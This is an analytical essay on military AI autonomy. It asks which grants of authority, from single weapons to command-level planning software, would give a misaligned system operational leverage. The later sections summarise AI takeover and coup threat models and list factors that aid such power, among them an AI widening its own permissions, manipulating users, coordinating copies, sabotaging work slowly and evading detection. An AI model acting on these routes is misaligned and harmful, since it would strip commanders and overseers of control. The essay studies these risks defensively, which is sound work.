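# Autonomy in weapons and autonomy in command: which military authority would give a misaligned AI power

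## Weapons, command and the authority that can be handed to a machine

Military autonomy is the use of machines to make decisions in war without a person making them at the time. The decision may be small, as when the seeker in a missile's nose picks the point on a ship's hull to hit. It may also be large, as software in a headquarters can propose which units fight tomorrow, where, and with how much fuel and ammunition. Most public argument has been about weapons. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, call this focus understandable because a machine that kills on its own raises the highest stakes. But they argue that AI has meanwhile moved beyond single weapons into planning and commanding whole operations.

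A grant of authority is permission, formal or only in practice, for a machine to decide something in place of a person. The power it gives the machine depends on where that decision falls in the armed forces' existing chain of decisions.

### The levels of war

Western armed forces divide their activities into three levels. At the strategic level, a government or an alliance decides what a war is for and what it will spend on it. At the operational level, commanders plan, conduct and sustain campaigns within a theatre to serve those strategic objectives, according to the NATO definitions that Trabucco and Larsen reproduce. At the tactical level, forces fight battles and engagements. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target.

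Suppose a government decides to drive an invader out of a province. Its theatre commander decides to cut the invader's supply route over the next three weeks, which means choosing which bridges, railway yards and fuel depots to attack and favouring some brigades over others. The pilot who bombs one of the bridges acts at the tactical level.

The operational level of war entered U.S. Army doctrine only in 1982, according to *Levels of Failure* (LeFever, 2020), a paper by a Marine Corps staff college student. LeFever thinks the model no longer works because officers now use it to relate tactics to national policy, whereas its designers wanted to tie tactical actions to military objectives. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) point out in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that a networked headquarters far from the fighting can watch and direct the people doing it, so the operational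 level might disappear or its superiors might bypass it. The levels are therefore more useful for measuring how far a decision reaches than for identifying who makes it. Software that feeds information to every headquarters at once could affect all three levels.

### Command and control

Command is the authority to decide, and control is the means of directing what follows. In the U.S. definition that Trabucco and Larsen quote, a designated commander exercises authority over assigned forces through an arrangement of personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. The theatre commander who orders the supply route cut is exercising command. The staff officers, radios, displays and timetables used to get aircraft over the bridge and report what happened are part of control. An older manual, the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2012), made the same distinction between the "art of command"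 and the "science of control".

In practice the two overlap. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-0.1, Command and Control* treats them as one activity of planning, preparing, executing and assessing, and describes the delegation of authority as centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution. Roughly, one commander holds the authority, several headquarters run parts of the operation, and crews carry it out.

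Machines took over parts of control long ago. Simonetti and Tripodi point to the years between the world wars, when radio and radar let commanders follow a battle from a distance. For the present, they use the work of John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel who described decision-making in combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expected automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, and expected people to keep deciding, because it takes judgement and professional experience. They also conceded that the search for speed might push people out of it. But deciding is hard to separate from the other steps. A commander who sees what software has selected, and chooses among options that software has written, still decides, but somebody or something else has already limited the information and the choices.

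### One target, from detection to assessment

The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding a target, deciding on a strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. American airmen divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that his service would soon be able to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later. The steps now appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, which the service's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) lists as current.

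A mobile missile launcher might drive out of a forest too late to be included in the day's plan. The find step begins before any sensor detects it, because commanders have already decided which kinds of target matter most and which areas to watch. Software may then flag the launcher in the imagery, and in doing so may also determine which of many objects a human analyst ever looks at.

To fix the launcher, staff must confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to hit it. A program can merge radar, image and signal data to propose an identification and coordinates. If the job needs another surveillance aircraft, a person decides whether to divert one from other work. That person is usually someone in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, but is sometimes the air commander.

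Tracking suits machines well. Software continuously updates the launcher's position, while people decide how long to keep a sensor on it when others also want that sensor. If the track breaks, staff go back to fixing the launcher's position, and sometimes to finding it again. They can also use the recorded data to trace the launcher back to its base.

Most of the human judgement happens in the fourth step, also called "target", which can take the longest. Staff check whether the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders limiting when forces may fight) allow a strike on the launcher. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose the effect they want, match it with an available aircraft and weapon, and obtain approval. A machine may estimate the harm and rank the pairings of weapon and target, but approval belongs to whoever holds the authority to engage.

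In the engage step, staff confirm that the launcher is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it before firing. Guidance software may then steer the weapon and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. In assessment, the last step, sensors collect images of the result. A program can compare these with earlier images and recommend a second strike, and a person decides whether to order it.

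Who holds the authority to fire varies within this procedure. For missions in the day's plan, the joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services in the operation, approves the plan, and the air commander then passes engagement authority to the crews. For a target that appears late, such as the launcher, the U.S. Air Force wants the authority to rest with the command post that has the best information and a direct line to the shooter, although for certain sensitive targets it may stay at a level above the joint force commander. Staff may have only minutes, so they run steps in parallel, and according to the doctrine, hurried strikes get less thought about matters such as fuse settings and the direction of attack. Where the aircraft that finds the target also carries the weapon, the final decisions can be made without a lengthy approval. Time pressure makes software attractive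 to the staff, but it also leaves them less time to check what the software produces.

### Automation, autonomy and systems that advise

An automated machine, such as an autopilot holding an aircraft at one altitude, follows steps that its designers fixed beforehand. Trabucco and Larsen define an autonomous system as one that can plan and decide a sequence of steps towards a specific goal without human intervention. People still set the goal. The boundary between automated and autonomous systems is blurred, and formal classifications of autonomy draw it in different places.

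That definition applies at any scale, from a drone planning the last two hundred metres of its flight to a program planning a month's campaign. Weapon-level autonomy means that a single weapon selects, tracks or strikes a target by itself within limits set before launch. Mission-level autonomy means that software divides an assigned task among a group of machines and adapts their actions until the task ends. Command-level autonomy means that software decides on plans, priorities or the allocation of forces across many units.

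Much military software consists of decision-support systems, which inform or recommend decisions that a person formally takes. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by the role left to people. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further human act, whereas the users of a decision-support system can accept, revise or reject its output. The three authors doubt that this power always gives people much control, because a reviewer may be short of time, unable to follow how the system reached its answer, and subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. Where a person formally approves but the machine's proposal settles the outcome, there is de facto delegation, so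 a machine can hold authority in practice that nobody has signed over to it.

A battle management system connects sensors, headquarters and weapons and helps assign tasks among them. The U.S. Air Force applies the name to AWACS and JSTARS, two types of crewed radar aircraft, though software increasingly does the connecting. People often confuse this work with command. *C2 Terms of Reference* (2023), from the Mitchell Institute, an American air power research institute, blames loose use of "command and control" for financial costs and lost opportunities, and calls for a clear account of how battle management relates to it. A rough way to distinguish battle management from command is by what a system may change. Battle management includes sending a different fighter against a missile launcher, while deciding that launchers matter more than bridges this week is part of command.

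### Misalignment

A misaligned system pursues objectives other than those its operators intend. *Off Target*, a working paper published in March 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, distinguishes this from unreliability. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot air-defence battery let through a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. The software had the intended objective but performed badly, so better software would have helped. Making a misaligned system more capable may only make it better at pursuing the wrong objective it has learned. Tests may miss the fault, because a wrong objective can produce correct-looking behaviour until conditions change. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent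 ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. Errors from misalignment are also more likely to compound. An imperfect logistics program wastes some effort, while a misaligned one errs steadily in the same direction and may counteract attempts to correct it.

Enemy tampering and misalignment have different origins. A system in which a hostile service has planted a hidden trigger may behave much like a misaligned one, and CNAS notes that many of the same tools help against both. But misalignment can arise in ordinary training, without an enemy's involvement, and may get worse as systems improve. Jamming is cruder than either, since it cuts a drone's radio link without changing the drone's objective.

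Little is known about how likely misalignment is in a military system. CNAS suspects that war makes it more likely to surface, because fighting keeps producing situations that training did not cover, and gives the example of a system trained for tactical success without regard for the risk of escalation. It also reports that there has been little research on whether military settings affect the tendency toward misalignment. It is therefore sensible to suppose that a military system is misaligned and consider what it could do with the authority it had.

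### A drone and a planning system

Two cases put that question at opposite ends of the scale.

A pilot steers a small attack drone towards an armoured vehicle and marks it on a video screen. A few hundred metres short, enemy jamming cuts the radio link. Software on board keeps the vehicle in view and flies the drone into it. In targeting-cycle terms, people found, fixed and chose the target, and the machine finished the tracking and the engagement. Nobody can call off the attack in those last seconds. The software's authority covers one warhead and one vehicle, and ends when the drone is destroyed. Some drones are given more authority. Trabucco and Larsen cite the Ukrainian Saker Scout, which recognises objects, navigates by sight when jamming blocks satellite positioning, and has a fully autonomous mode that Ukrainian forces have reportedly used.

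The other machine stays at headquarters and drafts the air tasking order, the document that tells aircrews what to do over a set period, normally 24 hours. Staff take 72 to 96 hours to build one, so they usually have about five under way at once: yesterday's under assessment, today's being flown, tomorrow's in production, and two more in earlier stages of planning. Suppose the software takes in the commander's guidance, the target lists and the state of the squadrons, and writes tomorrow's order, matching each target to an aircraft and a weapon. Officers review the draft and the joint force commander approves it. Formally the software has decided nothing, but the crews will fly what the order contains, and the order gives them their authority to engage.

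That formal limit may not last. According to CNAS, the systems that now support planning have no authority to execute decisions, but getting their full value would require integrating them with command systems, and pressure to relax such restrictions is growing. CNAS quotes the January 2026 AI strategy in which the Department of Defense accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

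The question here is how much operational leverage each grant of authority would give a misaligned system, meaning the ability to change the course of a conflict, or who holds power after it, against the operators' wishes and in a way they cannot easily reverse. Deciding what confers this leverage requires separate criteria. The claim to be tested is that autonomy in single weapons yields little lasting power and autonomy in command yields much. The first half is not obvious because nobody can stop the drone from killing, and an army may field thousands that run the same software. The second is not obvious because the planning system cannot fire a shot, and several officers stand between its draft and the first take-off.

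## How military autonomy is classified, and what the classifications leave out

Several schemes describe how much a military machine may decide. The best known describes seeing, deciding and acting as a loop, and classifies machines by the human's place in it. With a human "in the loop", the machine cannot act until that person decides. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts without supervision.

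These terms do not specify which loop is meant. A pilot who marks an armoured vehicle for a drone is in the loop for one attack. A commander who approves tomorrow's air tasking order is in the loop for every attack in it, but cannot examine each as closely as the pilot examined the vehicle. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS of the rules in force before 2023, the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

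### Functions and levels

Engineering psychologists have a finer scheme. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For the selection of decisions they gave ten levels of automation:

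1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
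10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

At level 4, software that assigns aircraft to targets proposes one aircraft for a missile launcher, and an officer does the rest. At level 5, it sends the order to the crew once the officer approves. At level 6, it sends the order after a delay, such as thirty seconds, unless the officer cancels, so an officer who is busy with something else has in effect agreed.

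The three psychologists let the level differ from one function to the next. A system may do nearly all of the analysis and almost none of the deciding, a distinction that is lost when people describe the whole system as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". The ten levels fit decisions best. They need adapting for gathering and analyzing information, where there may be nothing to approve or veto. A rougher test for those functions is whether anybody checks the machine's work before other people rely on it.

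### Definitions built around the weapon

Governments mostly classify weapons. The main American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It has three categories. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but its operators can step in and end an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with a human in the loop and the supervised one with a human on the loop.

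The classification therefore depends on who selects the target, which the Pentagon has not fully settled. One of its examples of a specific target group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm against such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the brigade or the drones selected those targets.

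The Directive does not ban autonomous weapons. As CSIS explained of the 2012 version, their developers must either pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption, and cyber weapons are exempt. Operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats said in 2016 that this standard was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Directive for not covering the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

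The Directive is overdue for revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update it. That deadline passed in early September, and there was apparently no public sign of a new version by late November.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, draws a similar boundary using what it calls critical functions, which are selecting a target and attacking it. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target and releases the bomb.

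*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers much more than the critical functions in the ICRC's test. It sorts autonomous capabilities into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines and with people) and health management (monitoring the machine's own faults and fuel). But its subject is weapons and related military machines, and drafting a campaign plan does not fit easily into any of the five categories.

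### Four hard cases

The table combines these schemes. Its rows are functions in the targeting and command cycle, and its columns show how much authority the machine has, with the nearest of the ten levels and the nearest loop term. The cases are a ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, which shoots down missiles in their last seconds of flight; loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area and then dive onto a target; a target-recommendation system; and a plan generator, which writes candidate plans, called courses of action, for a commander. The table includes two loitering munitions because they differ so much from each other.

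| Function | Proposes, and a person decides (levels 2–4, in the loop) | Acts once a person approves (level 5, in the loop) | Acts unless a person stops it (level 6, on the loop) | Acts without waiting (levels 7–10, out of the loop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and track objects | – | – | – | Defence gun; Harpy munition; Altius munition |
| Sort information and options | – | – | – | Target-recommendation system; plan generator |
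| Set priorities and allocate forces | Plan generator | – | – | – |
| Choose the target | Target-recommendation system | Altius munition, as reportedly used | Defence gun | Harpy munition |
| Strike | – | Altius munition, as reportedly used | Defence gun | Harpy munition |
| Assess the result | – | – | Defence gun | – |

A ship's crew switches the gun to automatic because an incoming missile leaves too little time for discussion. The gun then tracks and fires by itself, but a sailor can order it to stop. It is an autonomous weapon under both the Directive and the ICRC's test, although the Pentagon exempts supervised defensive systems like it from senior review. It has understandably drawn little attention in the debate, since it fires at missiles and protects the ship that carries it.

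Loitering munitions are harder to classify. Israel's Harpy could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, and according to Just Security, it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The American company Anduril sells Altius drones that can perform a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 maintains that a human operator carries out its precision strikes, but some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report on Libya that the drone had attacked retreating forces without an operator.

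The category thus depends on orders and settings as well as engineering. An army could move its Altius drones one column to the right by changing a procedure, and outsiders might never know. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not show how far people took part in a particular attack.

The target-recommendation system and the plan generator each occupy two cells. They only make proposals in the rows for decisions, but they act alone in the row for sorting information, because the first discards images and the second discards weak-looking plans before anyone sees them. A classification that gives each system a single label has to leave out one of these roles, and in practice it leaves out the sorting.

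### Software that is not a weapon

Suppose a target-recommendation system nominates 100 targets a day, and officers approve 80 of them. After two months, its nominations have led to 4,800 strikes. On paper, an operator selected every target, so the weapons were at most semi-autonomous and the software did not need the Directive's senior review. A new loitering munition that picked its own target even once would need that review, unless it qualified for an exemption. The classification does not depend on how carefully the officers examined each nomination.

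Just Security notes that it is unclear where "agentic warfare" systems belong in the Pentagon's categories. The term comes from the company Scale AI and refers to systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and offer courses of action to commanders at every level. The article also suggests that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon. If so, an inspector could examine every weapon and still miss it.

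Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the word "AI" is part of the difficulty. They sort military systems into four loose groups. The first is decision support, which includes processing intelligence and nominating targets. The second is weapons, from drones that need help only in the last stretch of flight to fully autonomous systems and swarms. The third is systems that support operations through logistics, help with missions or the development of new tactics. The fourth is software for an armed force's bureaucratic work. Each type has its own faults, so an objection to one may not apply to another. For instance, the worry that a drone will mistake a tractor for a tank has little bearing on a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

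In decision support, Wood and colleagues are concerned with how software frames a choice, which biases it may strengthen in its users, and how it could damage strategic thinking. One of their examples is MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir. It merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors and social media, and identifies objects and people of interest. Palantir says it also alerts users when conditions they have set are met and answers questions in plain English; none of these functions involves releasing a weapon.

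They are right to ask for precision, but they concede that their taxonomy describes systems and mostly leaves aside where and how forces use them. This omission is serious for the question of power. A recommendation program belongs to the same type whether one brigade uses it or every headquarters in an army does, though in the second case a fault could affect the whole war.

Rules still govern the use of decision-support software. The laws of war bind the commander who uses it, and NSPM-11 requires any AI that national security agencies adopt, whether or not it is part of a weapon, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to requiring alignment. It gave officials 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI, so in June 2026 there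 was not yet an agreed way to check whether a system met this requirement.

The Pentagon has had mixed results with an older set of guidelines, a 2021 memo that set out six tenets of "responsible AI", including verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten AI projects, among them tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the projects had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. However, four officials said that their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled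 three of its ten posts. The survey cannot establish a reliable rate of compliance, because it covered only ten of more than 300 projects and some of the ten were at an early stage. On the tenets' legal status, the review's director pointed out that they are in a memo, not a departmental instruction.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The document calls current practice "human in the loop" and envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's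 AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine looks ahead. Targeting doctrine governs the whole procedure for deciding what to attack, so if AI may initiate actions there, the move from the left of the table towards the right could extend well beyond the strike itself.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

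The international negotiations also concern weapons. They have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The systems under discussion match the Directive's first category, and the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. That description excludes software that recommends a target and then waits for an officer to decide.

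The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without deciding whether a possible instrument on autonomous weapons should be legally binding. A group of governmental experts had agreed beforehand on elements of the instrument but not on that question. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

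Nearly 100 states had pushed for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The ICRC regretted the result and pointed to an October 2026 resolution in which 163 states at the UN General Assembly's First Committee had called for negotiations. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Even if states adopted all of this in 2028, a plan generator would remain unregulated unless they also widened the definition.

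### Anthropic and the Pentagon

These categories figure in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

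The department was using Claude by then. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that national security agencies were using it extensively for tasks such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. According to press reports, it was also part of Maven, a Pentagon system for intelligence, targeting and command.

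Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons limit was technical. In the same statement, quoted in Fortune (2026), Amodei argued that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The company opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but DW also quotes his view that AI can undermine democratic values in "a narrow set of cases". He rejected the Pentagon's last contract language because, he said, it made almost no progress on either limit.

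The Pentagon denied wanting the uses Anthropic feared. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He asked for access for "all lawful purposes". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called this a common-sense request that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations and endangering troops. On this account, the Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful uses to permit.

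In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised functions. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* adds that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its motive.

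In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

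In public, both sides argued about the right-hand end of two rows of the table, where a machine chooses a target and strikes it without a human decision. Claude's known work was in the row for sorting information, and neither side's stated reasons treated that work as a problem of autonomy. But both arguments apply to that work too. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets, its errors in sorting intelligence may also lead to bad strikes. Anthropic could answer that analysts and officers are there to catch those errors, but this answer holds only to the extent that they do catch them.

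The Pentagon's argument also applies to misaligned models. The appeals court took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The judges were thinking of restrictions that a company had built in, but a misaligned model could do the same damage by withholding its work at a critical moment, even if it controlled no weapons. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from the supplier but not from the model's own objectives. It also prevents a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault from switching the model off on its own authority.

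## What would give a misaligned system operational leverage

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was largely about machines that kill without a human decision. Killing is the most visible thing a misaligned system could do with military authority, but it may not be the most consequential. Military authority can give a system the power to destroy, which is the ability to damage people and things directly, and the power to steer, which is the ability to decide what other people and machines attack, protect or leave alone. A system can have much of one power and little of the other.

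During a recent U.S. Navy test at sea, a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026). The Coast Guard had to rescue the tug's captain. Although the drone could exert physical force directly, the harm went no further than the tug.

The other accident, which involved no weapon, happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An American special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, before an official looked more closely and found the mistake. Thorne recounts this in *Why the most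 dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, citing a CNN investigation in which one source said the report "almost started a war". As far as anyone has reported, neither the drone nor the chatbot was misaligned. But the chatbot could only write text, and its mistake still led one nuclear power's forces to prepare to board another's ship.

### Military force in accounts of AI takeover

The best-known accounts of AI takeover focus more on what an AI can do than on what authority an army has given it. Holden Karnofsky's *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* (2022) restates his earlier argument that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if something directed them towards that goal. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, outlines how he thought this might happen. In his scenario, up to hundreds of millions of copies of AIs with roughly human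 ability gather resources at physical sites where people cannot interfere, and coordinate while people are unable to oversee them. None of this requires an army to give an AI a position of authority, although a military deployment could supply the copies, the connections between them and the guarded sites.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the prerequisites for an AI to seek takeover into three groups. The system must be able to plan in pursuit of goals, its goals must be of a suitable kind, and its incentives and constraints must together make seeking takeover rational. He points out that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and by many routes. If that assumption is false, the AI faces trade-offs, because people may shut it down after a failed attempt. A military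 post would change a system's incentives by making an attempt more likely to succeed, though it would not give the system bad goals.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is much more specific about armed force. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, observes that even dictators depend on other people, who may refuse to help. Robots and drones that fully replaced soldiers and obeyed one person would remove this restraint. A small group might also build such machines in secret, or hack into those the state's armed forces already have. Forethought argues that in either case, control of a fraction of the forces might be enough, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

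That last condition is hard to meet, and the historical battalions were made up of people who had joined the plot or at least followed their officers. Aircrews will carry out an order that looks routine, but they would probably balk at bombing their own parliament. A system that directs human units may therefore command a large force for tasks that look ordinary but almost none for a coup. The difference shrinks as armies replace soldiers with machines. Forethought is also writing about AI well beyond today's systems, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

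The plotters in Forethought's scenarios are human. But if they relied on an AI that was hiding its misalignment, it might take power from them after the coup. They would already have given it much of the authority it needed to do so, because they couldn't have carried out the coup otherwise.

### The state of vulnerability

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research study loss of control. In most definitions, this means that people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. They rated scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Of the 40 scenarios assessed, 12 were concrete enough to plot. Eight of these fell into a middle category, in which the damage is great and containment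 is costly but possible. The other four fell into the most extreme category, which includes human extinction. An AI that escalated a military conflict into mutual bombing would usually belong in the middle category.

Researchers do not agree on which abilities an AI would need to cause such events, or how much of each. Stix and colleagues therefore look at three things outside the model. The deployment context is the model's job and setting. A model that only transcribes old documents for an army presents a different risk from a model in an active targeting system. Affordances are the means a system has to act on the world, such as a connection to an email server. Permissions are what it is authorised to do with those means, such as reading messages but not sending them.

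A state of vulnerability exists when a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get by itself, enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control once a catalyst appears. The catalyst may be misalignment or a malfunction. Stix and colleagues compare the situation to sitting on a powder keg. An army could enter this state over several years of sensible-looking upgrades, while all its systems worked as intended.

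The paper's further claim, that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control, is harder to assess. It comes from a theoretical map of possible futures with no probabilities attached, and almost any accident will happen "eventually" if the conditions for it last long enough. The paper's definition also requires a highly capable AI, so broad permissions alone do not create the danger. Still, the approach is practical because an inspector can examine a system's permissions today without knowing its objectives.

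### Eight criteria

These accounts suggest eight things to check about any grant of authority. No single source sets out the whole list, and some items have better support than others.

1. Number of forces affected. An inspector can count the units whose orders or supplies would change if the system's output changed. Forethought's few battalions suggest that the number need not be large. It also recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, a limit that makes as much sense for a single model.

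2. Choice of objectives. The system may be able to change what the forces are trying to achieve, or only how they go about it. The support here is indirect. Stix and colleagues treat a system's job as part of its risk, and Forethought counts strategic planning among the abilities that could enable a coup, but neither singles out the setting of objectives. The reason for including it is that a system confined to choosing means has to pursue its own aims under cover of somebody else's.

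3. Duration of the grant. Authority may lapse after minutes or continue until somebody withdraws it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, would make fully autonomous engagement a "mission-tailored exception". Time also matters for quieter misconduct. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* mentions slow sabotage of computer security as something a capable model could do while still deployed as its developer intended.

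4. Access to information. This means the reports, maps and databases the system can read. The chatbot that misjudged the Chinese ship's cargo drew on classified as well as public material. In the terms of Stix and colleagues, such access is an affordance, and a misaligned system would need it to find out where its operators were weak.

5. Ability to widen its own permissions. Stix and colleagues describe a technical route, in which an AI with access to cloud accounts and credentials gives itself more resources or privileges. They also describe a human route, in which it manipulates poorly informed users into granting them.

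6. Coordination among copies. Karnofsky's scenario depends on it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, explains that armies have layers of command because nobody can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, whereas robots could coordinate their behaviour without these layers. There is a serious objection, which is that copies would have to trust one another, and any method that let AIs verify each other's intentions might help human overseers to verify them too.

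7. Difficulty of detection. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes what happens when AI that even its programmers cannot fully explain enters institutions that already work in secret. Outsiders find it harder to check the government's decisions, and officials may not fully understand how they reached their own. IST's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), from an American security think tank, expects that people would lose control gradually at first, without any obvious alarm.

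8. Difficulty of reversal. This corresponds to what Stix and colleagues call persistence. ARI adds that once a force has fielded a system, the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed", because they depend on choices its designers have already made.

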